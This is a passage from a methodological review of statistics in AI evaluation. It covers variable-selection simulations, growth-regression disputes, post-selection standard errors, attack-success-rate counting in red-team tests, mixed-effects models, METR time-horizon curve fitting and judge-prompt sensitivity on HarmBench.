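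| Money supply, government purchases (coefficient −0.023) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Money supply, government purchases (−0.32) | 70.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| Money supply, government purchases (−0.65) | 81.1% | 31.4% | 8.0% |

The significance level matters so much because keeping even one irrelevant variable counts as a failure. With 40 independent irrelevant candidates, the chance of keeping none is 67% at the 1% level, 13% at 5% and 1.5% at 10%. The program did somewhat better than these figures, probably because the economic series are correlated.

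The last three models differ only in how strongly government purchases affect the outcome. When that effect is tiny, the program almost never finds the full model at any significance level. It finds the money supply but misses government purchases, which no method could reliably detect with only 139 quarters of data.

Becker and colleagues also found a programming mistake in the original experiment. The script was supposed to generate error terms that carry over from quarter to quarter and fade slowly, but they lasted only one extra quarter. As a result, no combination of the 40 candidates could exactly reproduce the true process in five of the designs. Correcting the script raised the recovery rate from 1.2% to 77.0% in one of these designs and from 23.6% to 75.7% in another, but hardly changed it in two others. Some of the original "failures" may have been sensible, since adding extra lags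 was the only way to approximate a process that the general model did not contain.

Hendry and Krolzig reported similar jumps for the same two designs in 1999, when they reran the experiments with PcGets. Becker and colleagues suggest that the corrected script may explain those gains. If so, the gains came less from the newer algorithm than from starting with a general model that contains the true one.

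Hansen (1999) argued in *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'* that simple information criteria work at least as well as the Hoover–Perez algorithm. This claim is hard to settle because every criterion implies a significance level, and the choice of level can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Becker and colleagues found that the Hoover–Perez algorithm did best at a level of 0.04%, where it recovered about 94% of the models on average, leaving aside variables too weak to detect. Performance dropped quickly on either side of that level, and a researcher with real data would not know which level was best.

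Like a multiverse analysis, their own algorithm fits many specifications. For each dataset, it draws 128 at random and measures how much the BIC changes when each variable is added or removed. It then adds variables in order of importance until an F-test no longer rejects the smaller model against the general one, and repeats this with variables ranked by t statistic. With its best settings, the full version recovered 98.9% of the models, again excluding the undetectable variables, and it was much less sensitive to its settings than the Hoover–Perez algorithm.

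### Gauge and potency with many candidates

When only exact matches count, a model with one surplus variable scores no better than a useless one. Castle and colleagues measured gauge and potency, which are more informative, in 1,000 repetitions of a search through 1,000 candidate variables with 2,000 observations. Ten candidates were relevant, with expected t statistics between 2 and 6.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured rates.

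| Significance level | Gauge | Potency | Relevant variables kept | Irrelevant variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 81% | 8.1 of 10 | 10.0 of 990 |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 69% | 6.9 of 10 | 1.0 of 990 |

The gauge matched the significance level, and the potency matched the average power of ten separate t-tests. By these measures, searching through 990 irrelevant variables did no harm. But at the 1% level, more than half of the variables in a typical final model are irrelevant. The 0.1% level removes nearly all of these, but it also drops more of the weaker relevant variables. In theory, a variable with an expected t statistic of 2 is kept 28% of the time at the 1% level and 10% at the 0.1% level, while one with an expected t statistic of 6.5 is almost always kept.

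This experiment did not test multi-path search, because the candidates were independent and the program needed to fit the general model only once. It confirms the arithmetic of t-tests on a large scale but provides little evidence about correlated candidates.

Castle and colleagues tested Autometrics on smaller problems. With 10 independent candidate variables and 75 observations, its potency was close to the power of a single t-test. Its gauge was close to the significance level with the specification tests off. With the tests on, the gauge was 1 to 2 percentage points too high when the relevant variables were strong and even higher when they were weak, probably because dropping some irrelevant variables would have made the model fail those tests.

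They then tried correlated variables with time lags, using 100 observations and up to 147 candidates. The gauge rose above the significance level as more variables became relevant, though they did not consider the differences substantial. With many weak relevant variables, the search usually added less error than the significance tests would have caused even if the analyst had started from the right variables. The search added more when there were a few strong variables among many irrelevant ones.

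The weak variables matter most to an evaluator. If a prompt feature has an expected t statistic of 2, a single test at the 5% level detects it only half the time, and a test at the 1% level about a quarter of the time. A search cannot do much better, so a feature's absence from the final model is poor evidence that it has no effect.

### Comparisons with Lasso and multiple testing

*Lasso*, a popular alternative, fits a regression while penalizing large coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. Hué and colleagues compared it with Autometrics for estimating one effect of interest, whose true value was zero. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 400 observations and 210 independent control variables, of which 10 mattered. In the table, "Twice" refers to the double selection they recommend, which selects controls once for the outcome and once for the variable of interest. The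 root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the total error.

| Method | Bias | RMSE | Potency | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with all 210 controls | 0.001 | 0.075 | 100% | 100% |
| Autometrics once, 5% level | 0.083 | 0.114 | 43% | 3.6% |
| Autometrics twice, 5% level | 0.010 | 0.056 | 91% | 8.2% |
| Autometrics twice, 1% level | 0.026 | 0.060 | 81% | 2.0% |
| Lasso twice, penalty with lowest prediction error | 0.001 | 0.060 | 100% | 21.6% |
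| Lasso twice, stricter penalty | 0.034 | 0.070 | 77% | 1.9% |

A single Autometrics search did worse than no selection. It controlled the gauge but missed more than half of the relevant controls, which biased the estimate. Selecting twice fixed most of this. The double versions of Autometrics and Lasso performed about equally well when Lasso used a suitable penalty. With another common penalty, Lasso kept under 5% of the relevant controls and had a bias of 0.169.

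Strong negative correlations between neighbouring controls increased Lasso's bias, while the bias of double Autometrics stayed close to zero. Hué and colleagues both proposed double Autometrics and designed the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

*Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from small models to large ones. At each step, its method adds the most significant remaining variable, but only if that variable passes a threshold that rises with the number of candidates left, much like Bonferroni's correction. The paper tests the method on 108 designs with four relevant variables and 100 to 300 candidates, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each design. Four of the irrelevant candidates are *proxies*, which have no effect themselves but are correlated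 with the relevant variables.

Their method recovered the exact model in 89% of datasets in the median design. A refined version of Lasso did so in 84%. Ordinary Lasso did so in 37% with a strict penalty and in under 1% with the penalty that predicts best. In the hardest design, their method succeeded only 19% of the time. With 300 observations, the refined Lasso beat their method by 93% to 92%.

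These results do not address the general-to-specific objection that expanding searches can miss variables whose effects cancel. All four relevant variables had the same positive effect, and common factors made them positively correlated, so their effects reinforced one another. The experiment also did not include Autometrics.

No model selection method is best in every situation. Castle, Qin and Reed (2011), in *Using Model Selection Algorithms to Obtain Reliable Coefficient Estimates*, surveyed many methods and found that keeping every candidate variable, the worst strategy overall, was the best when every candidate was relevant.

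### The growth-regression dispute

Unlike simulations, real data do not come with a known right answer. Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have dozens of candidate causes and only about a hundred countries. A cause that is significant in one study is often not significant in another that uses different controls. Economists therefore disputed both what causes growth and what makes a result robust.

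On one view, a coefficient is trustworthy if it holds up across many models. Leamer's extreme bounds analysis applies this idea so strictly that one regression out of millions can make a finding "fragile", however badly that regression fits. *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (Sala-i-Martin, 1997) compared millions of growth models.

Hendry and Krolzig replied that estimating millions of models was pointless. They argued that if the general model is right, most of the smaller ones are wrong because they omit something relevant, so agreement among them is little evidence for a result. One general model is enough, in their view, provided the analyst tests it and reduces it properly. Hoover and Perez (2000), in *Three attitudes towards data mining*, likewise argued that robustness is not in general a reason to believe a result.

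Hendry and Krolzig's larger dataset covered 138 countries and 62 candidate variables, and came in five versions, each with missing values filled in differently. They ran PcGets on each version, pooled the 24 variables that it kept in at least one, and stacked the five versions to make the final selection. Stacking makes the sample look five times its real size, so they multiplied the standard errors by 2.276 to compensate.

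The final model had six terms: a constant, years of openness to trade, investment in equipment, the Confucian and Protestant shares of the population, and a measure of revolutions and coups. In a 2004 study, Hoover and Perez had selected the same variables with a different algorithm and a looser significance level. At the 1% level, only openness, investment in equipment and the Confucian share would remain.

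The smaller dataset had complete records for 72 countries and 41 candidate variables. PcGets selected 17 terms from it (16 variables and a constant), which explained 91% of the variation in growth, compared with 44% for the model from the larger dataset. Only investment in equipment and the Confucian share appeared in both final models. Hendry and Krolzig thought the choice of countries, the filled-in values, or growth itself influencing some of the candidates might explain the difference. Whatever the reason, the models selected from the two samples differ too much to settle what drives growth.

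Their case also depends on testing the general model, and the evidence from those tests is incomplete. The residuals of the six-term model had a clearly uneven spread, which Hendry and Krolzig thought might come from the stacking. The smaller dataset had too few countries to run that test on the general model. They also doubted the accuracy of the data, whether all relevant variables were included, and whether one equation can describe such different countries. As a partial check, they suggested adding an indicator for each of the 138 countries. At a significance level of 0.5%, fewer than one should be retained by chance, so retaining several would show that the equation does not fit those countries.

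Hué and colleagues returned to the subject with 90 observations and 60 controls. They asked whether poorer countries grow faster and so catch up, which would give initial income a negative effect on growth. Most versions of Lasso found a significant negative effect, but double Autometrics did not. They traced the disagreement mainly to one variable, the ratio of imports to GDP:

| Final regression | Effect of initial income (90% interval) |
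|---|---|
| Double Autometrics, with import ratio | −0.026 (−0.057 to 0.005) |
| Double Autometrics, without import ratio | −0.041 (−0.071 to −0.011) |
| Double Lasso, with import ratio | −0.031 (−0.066 to 0.003) |
| Double Lasso, without import ratio | −0.046 (−0.073 to −0.018) |

This is more useful than calling the result "fragile", because readers can see which choice to argue about. But it does not show that poor countries fail to catch up, since all four estimates are negative and the intervals that include zero also include sizeable effects. In Hendry and Krolzig's 17-term model, selected from other data by the same family of methods, initial income had a strongly significant negative effect.

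The evidence for including the import ratio is also modest. In the two Autometrics searches for variables that predict growth, its t statistics were 2.6 and 2.1. A t-test also cannot show whether imports are a confounder or one of the ways initial income affects growth. If they are one of the ways, an analyst who wants the total effect of initial income should leave them out.

The two ideas of robustness therefore work better together than either side acknowledged. Varying the specification shows which choice matters, and an encompassing test shows whether the data reject one of the options. When the data barely distinguish the options, as in this case, the analyst should report both.

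### Standard errors after a search

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the effect of a scaffold on harm scores. Prompt length has a 0.7 correlation with scaffold use, and the t statistic for length would average 2. The evaluator keeps length in the regression if it is significant at the 5% level, then reports the usual 95% confidence interval for the scaffold effect, as though the final model had been fixed in advance.

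With a large sample, length stays in the model about 52% of the time. When the evaluator drops it, the scaffold estimate absorbs part of length's effect, which biases the estimate by about two standard errors. In those cases the interval contains the true value only half the time. Over all samples, the "95%" interval contains the true value about 73% of the time. If the correlation were 0.9, that would fall to about 50%.

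Perhaps the evaluator could calculate the correct distribution and widen the interval to match. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate the Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, proved that no method can do this reliably. The true distribution G depends on the unknown effects θ of the variables under test. For any fixed θ, an estimate Ĝ can become accurate as the sample size n grows. But for any such estimate, there are positive numbers R and δ for which

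sup over ‖θ‖ < R of P(|Ĝ(t) − G(t)| > δ) → 1

However large the sample, some values of θ make the estimate of the distribution badly wrong with probability close to one. The effects that cause this shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so they are always near the margin of significance. A larger sample would settle whether prompt length matters, but some weaker variable would then be at the margin. Resampling the data does not solve the problem. Leeb and Pötscher proved the result for a general-to-specific procedure and extended it to many others, including selection by information criteria.

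Hendry and his co-authors have replied in two ways. One is to correct the estimates for selection. A variable stays in the model only if its t statistic exceeds a threshold c, so the estimates that survive are too large on average. If the expected t statistic is 2 and c is 1.96, the average among survivors is 2.77. The excess, for an expected t statistic ψ, is

r(ψ, c) = [φ(c − ψ) − φ(−c − ψ)] / [1 − Φ(c − ψ) + Φ(−c − ψ)]

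where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Since ψ is unknown, Castle and colleagues approximate it in two steps:

1. Subtract the excess implied by the observed t statistic: t₁ = t − r(t, c).
2. Recalculate the excess from t₁ and subtract that instead: t₂ = t − r(t₁, c). Then multiply the coefficient by t₂/t.

The correction hardly changes a t statistic of 5 but greatly shrinks one near the significance threshold. If the evaluator of models A and B would have reported only a significant gap, the correction would shrink the z statistic from 2.14 to about 1.0 and the gap from 5.0 to about 2.3 percentage points. In the simulation with 1,000 candidates, the correction roughly halved the mean squared error for the irrelevant variables that the search kept and changed it little for the relevant ones.

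This correction does not solve the problem in the scaffold example, where the evaluator always keeps the scaffold term and its estimate is biased because another term was dropped. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their correction does not account for bias from wrongly omitted variables. The correction also does not provide a valid confidence interval for the adjusted estimate.

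Their other reply is that most effects are unproblematic, because any fixed effect moves far from the threshold as the sample grows, so only a narrow band of values causes problems. This is true, but disputed findings tend to be in that band, as the import ratio and the gap between A and B are.

Double selection makes a search much less likely to drop an important confounder. But the evidence for double Autometrics comes mainly from simulations, and in theirs, Hué and colleagues measured bias and RMSE, not how often the confidence intervals contain the true value. Kapetanios and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, estimates after their search behave as if the right variables had been known from the start. They note that this result, too, is not uniform near the selection boundary.

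An evaluator with many prompts and few candidate variables can avoid the problem by reporting the general model without reducing it. In the simulation by Hué and colleagues, this gave an RMSE about 35% higher than double Autometrics, even with 210 controls for 400 observations. With a dozen prompt features and thousands of responses, the increase would usually be much smaller. The evaluator can also re-estimate the selected model on new prompts, which removes the exaggeration caused by selecting and estimating on the same data, but not any bias from a confounder that the search dropped.

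The problem also disappears when the variable of interest is uncorrelated with everything being tested, as in a linear regression comparing A and B. Testing every topic in both formats, with and without the scaffold, would protect the estimate of the scaffold's effect in the same way.

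## Re-analyses that change the summary measure or the statistical model

After a judge has scored every response, the evaluator still has to choose control variables, a way to combine the scores into a single number, and a statistical model to calculate an interval around that number. The scores can be combined in several ways if each prompt has more than one response. Changing the summary measure or the statistical model can reverse or erase a difference between two AI models, even if everyone agrees on the scores.

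### Counting attempts

In red-team tests, evaluators deliberately try to draw harmful responses from a model, and they usually report an *attack success rate*. The name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is really the share of harmful goals achieved, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

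1 − (1 − p)^K

This is the family-wise error formula again, with harmful responses in place of false positives. For p = 1%, it gives:

| Attempts per prompt (K) | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses per prompt and scored the most promising one, while for the second they scored a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The first method may still be more effective, but these two rates don't show that it is.

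Prompts differ in how likely they are to make a model fail, so two models with similar failure rates after one attempt can have very different rates after ten. Suppose model A always fails on the same 60 prompts and never on the other 340. Model B fails 40% of the time on those 60 and 4.7% of the time on the rest, which averages 10%. With one response per prompt, B looks safer, at 10% against 15%. If a prompt counts as failed when any of its responses fails, B's rate rises to 17% with two responses and 47% with ten, while A's stays at 15%.

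Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More random sampling lowered the success probability of many prompts and raised that of others slightly from almost zero. These changes cancelled out in the average single-attempt rate, but the small increases made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely for the prompts that had them.

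An evaluator who has stored all the responses can recalculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. If c of the K responses to a prompt are harmful, a random draw of k of them includes at least one harmful response with probability

1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One harmful response out of 50, for example, gives a ten-attempt rate of 20%. Averaging over prompts puts two studies on the same footing. The calculation does not work in the other direction. A prompt with p = 1% produces no harmful response in 50 attempts about 60% of the time, yet would almost certainly produce one in 392. It also needs the individual scores, which studies often do not keep. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data were not detailed enough.

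Counting any success also magnifies judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model has a measured rate of 1% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Even with one attempt, the expected rate depends on the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) as well as the true rate α:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

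In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true harmful-response rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. An evaluator who estimated these error rates from human labels could calculate the true rate of 50% for both systems, but could not do so by changing how attempts are counted.

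Capability benchmarks use the same kind of measure, Pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) instead recommends a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate, which ranked models more stably in simulations and on mathematics benchmarks. In safety evaluations, the average is suitable for measuring the risk when a user asks once, but a developer worried about someone who keeps trying needs the any-of-K rate, preferably for several values of K.

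The paper's rule for declaring a difference is also strict, since the two models' intervals must not overlap. The intervals for A and B run from about 12% to 19% and from about 7% to 13%, so they overlap even though the usual test gives p = 0.03. If two intervals of equal width just touch, p is already about 0.006.

### Models of the same scores

Suppose the evaluator settles on the average rate and collects five responses from A to each of the 400 prompts, 15% of them harmful. A yes-or-no score with this average has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Let 0.0775 of this come from differences between prompts and 0.05 from variation between responses to the same prompt. With J prompts and R responses to each, the standard error for the wider population of similar prompts is

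√[0.0775/J + 0.05/(J × R)]

If only these 400 prompts matter, the first term disappears.

| Assumption | Standard error, one response per prompt | Standard error, five responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Only these 400 prompts matter | 1.1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| The prompts are a sample of similar ones | 1.8 pp | 1.5 pp |
| All responses are independent | 1.8 pp | 0.8 pp |

Averaging all 2,000 scores and using the textbook formula gives the last row, which is wrong for both questions because each prompt has five responses. A *clustered standard error*, which treats all the responses to one prompt as a single unit, gives the second row. It assumes many independent clusters. If the 400 prompts were 40 scenarios, each reworded ten times, the scenario would be the right cluster, and the standard error would probably be larger.

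This choice can determine whether a difference between two models is significant. Suppose two models have these same variances and differ by 3 pp, and their harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. The gap is 4.2 standard errors for the fixed set of prompts but 1.9 for the wider population, just short of significance. Collecting more responses per prompt would barely shrink the standard error for the wider population, because most of that uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the set.

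NIST, in its 2026 guidance on statistical models, compared such averages with *mixed-effects models* for 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. In its simplest form, a mixed-effects model for harmful responses would be

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = a_i + b_j

Here p_ij is the probability that model i responds harmfully to prompt j, a_i is the model's general tendency to respond harmfully, and b_j is how provocative the prompt is. The analysis assumes that the b's follow a normal distribution. The equation also assumes that each prompt is equally provocative for every model, which would fail if developers had trained their models to refuse different things.

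These assumptions let the analyst use every model's responses to learn about each prompt. NIST found that, for the wider population of questions, well-specified mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions, but they were less consistent when repeatedly answering the same logic question, while more of the variation on the table problems was between questions. An evaluator with money for extra data should therefore favour more repeats for the logic questions and more questions for the table problems.

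A mixed model can also appear to contradict a simple average because it reports a different quantity. If an AI model's harmful rate averages 15% and the prompt effects b_j have a standard deviation of 2, its rate on a typical prompt (b_j = 0) is only about 6%, because a few very provocative prompts pull the average up. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one AI model's typical-prompt rate with another's average rate.

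*Hierarchical Bayesian models* go further by giving each level of an evaluation, such as prompts within topics, its own distribution. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a general framework of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data, including those too expensive to repeat many times. The main practical difference is in claims about subgroups. Suppose that on one topic with 40 prompts, A gives 14 harmful responses and B gives 6. The gap is 20 pp with a standard error of 9.4, and a separate test gives p = 0.04. A hierarchical model moves this estimate towards the overall gap of 5 pp:

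estimate = 5 + w × (20 − 5), where w = τ² / (τ² + 9.4²)

Here τ measures how much the true gap varies between topics. If τ is 5 pp, the estimate is about 8 pp, with an interval from just below zero to 17 pp. If τ is 10 pp, the estimate is about 13 pp. The claim that A is much worse on this topic therefore depends on τ, which may be hard to estimate from only a few topics. In that case the evaluator's prior for τ affects the result, so the report should also give results under other reasonable priors.

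Arawjo chose a frequentist framework for small AI evaluations but acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. Arawjo also thinks these disputes matter much less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty, or of running tests on raw judge scores. For an overall gap as large as 40% against 10%, every statistical model described here would support the same conclusion. Their results are most likely to differ for modest gaps, subgroups and repeated responses. If an evaluator picks the model after seeing the scores, the scores can influence that choice, so a change of estimator like the one in Gringras's scaffold study needs to be disclosed.

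### A time horizon rests on a fitted curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the *50% time horizon*, which depends much more heavily on its statistical model. It is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. It measures capability rather than harmful behaviour, but developers and governments use such estimates to judge how dangerous an AI model could be.

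The version in use in early 2026 had about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and each model usually attempted each task eight times. METR fits the following curve separately for every model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

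Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the new record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. In the fit, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds three times as much to the loss as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 90% (ln 1,000 against ln 10). A few careless errors on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Replacing those errors with successes raised the slope, β, from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

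In an earlier note, METR (2026) acknowledged the reverse problem, that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely completes. Critics had also found poor fits. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

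The March analysis tried many alternative analyses, and the table gives their results for Opus 4.6. The number for a common slope is worked back from METR's noise-corrected value.

| Specification | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published model | 11 h 59 min |
| No weighting by task family | changes by less than 10% |
| Same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
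| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR had already fixed one mistake, a penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the 50% time horizons of recent models. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

The form of the curve affected the horizon estimates more than the weighting did. Across 11 alternative curves, including several without a fixed formula, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also refitted each curve with one task family left out at a time and checked how well it predicted the results for that family. The curve with a common slope predicted best, which is a reason to prefer its lower estimate to the published one. Several other curves predicted about as well as METR's own.

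Restricting the analysis to private tasks guards against models having seen the public ones in training. For most models, this changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can influence the estimate.

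The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimated that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses for untimed tasks are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from 0% to 60%. Capping all lengths at eight hours reduced recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

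METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally produce estimates within its confidence intervals. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so almost any specification would pass this check. The intervals reflect which tasks happened to be in the set. They do not account for a choice of curve that pushes the estimate in one direction, and most of the alternatives lowered the estimate. If a developer's safety policy required extra safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would need them under the published model but not if the estimate used only private tasks.

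### The trend is steadier than the level

Claims about how fast horizons grow are more robust. If a correction multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic scale shifts but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's noise correction lowered them. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

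If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, which could bias the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced the logistic curve with one that assumes only that success never rises with task length. Estimates for individual models changed, but the doubling time stayed at roughly four months.

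Changing the tasks had little effect on the long-run trend. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The choice of period had a larger effect. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) on the newer data alone, compared with more than six months over the full period.

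That re-analysis also fitted four trend models, only one of which was steady exponential growth. All four described the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The finding that horizons have doubled about every four months therefore holds in most of the published re-analyses, but the forecast that they will keep doubling at that rate relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with the existing data.

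### What has become harder to measure

By early 2026, METR's task set had few tasks hard enough for the best models, so there was little data for the upper end of the curve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

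Harder tasks give scores some room to rise again, but they do not cover work whose success is difficult to check. METR therefore added tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

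The kind of task can affect the result more than any choice of curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run and serve models. A 50% horizon for this work would be around two hours or a little more, far below METR's 27 hours. The two results do not conflict, because the agents, tasks and time estimates all differ, but neither figure can be generalized to all AI research.

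Re-analysis cannot show how much the ratings by METR's staff depend on who gives them. That would take a second set of scorers.

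## Experiments that vary judges, prompts and parsing

Researchers have to rescore the same responses to find out how much a safety score depends on the scorer. Several teams have done this with different judges, or with one judge under different instructions. Government institutes have also each run the same benchmark on the same model with their own software and compared the results.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

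An LLM judge works from a prompt that explains what counts as harmful, and most benchmarks use one fixed prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording matters. HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 400 requests for harmful behaviour in seven categories. Zhang collected one response to each request from each of six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the responses under 12 prompts, which produced 28,812 judgments.

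All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour. They followed a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The judge had to either split each response into claims and assess them one by one or give a single overall assessment. The prompt either gave the judge an expert persona or used neutral language. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

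| Model | Lowest and highest harmful rate | Swing across all 12 prompts | Largest swing from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 24.2 pp | 20.1 pp |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 18.6 pp | 14.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 17.1 pp | 13.9 pp |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 13.8 pp | 10.7 pp |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 4.2 pp | 3.6 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 pp | 2.1 pp |

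DeepSeek's swing was 24.2 pp (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Parse failures were too rare to explain a swing of this size, making up 4.6% of the judgments overall and between 3.6% and 5.4% for each prompt.

A swing is the gap between two extremes, so adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it. Averages compare the three factors more fairly. Across all six models, the judge flagged 10.7% of responses when it assessed claims one by one and 13.6% when it assessed the whole response. The rates were 11.4% with a persona and 12.9% without. For the three wordings, Zhang's figures average 11.0%, 8.4% and 17.0%. Rewording therefore shifted the average rate more than either deliberate change did.

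It is unclear why the third wording was so strict. Zhang points to its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the neutral prompts in the third wording had no persona and were strict too.

The order of the models changed much less than their scores. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite, and its average across pairs of prompts was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so two prompts typically disagreed about the order of fewer than one of them. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and counted how often a pair of models changed order between any of the 12 prompts:

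| Pair of models | Resamples in which the order changed |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet | 83.6% |
| Kimi and Sonnet | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax | 51.5% |
| Kimi and MiniMax | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Sonnet | 11.7% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi | 11.1% |
| The other eight pairs | 1.0% or less |

The eight stable pairs include all five with DeepSeek, which had the highest harmful rate under every prompt. The percentages for the other pairs overstate how unstable the ranking was, because a resample counts towards them even if the order under only one of the 12 prompts differs from the order under the others. In the original data, Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, less safe under two, and tied with it under one. Each of the next three pairs in the table changed order or tied under only one prompt. Sonnet was also the judge, and the experiment could not show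 whether it favoured its own responses.

Copyright requests appear to account for most of the sensitivity. The harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 pp between prompts, compared with 5.4 pp for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, and zero for harassment. The overall rate, averaged across all six models, ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a range of about 12 pp. Copyright requests are a quarter of the benchmark, so a 39.6 pp change in their rate moves the overall rate by about 10 pp.

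An evaluator who cares only about dangerous information might get a steadier score by dropping the copyright requests. But a small swing can still be large relative to the average harmful rate. For chemical and biological requests, the swing was 4.3 percentage points and the average rate was 5.5%.

### Which judge is right

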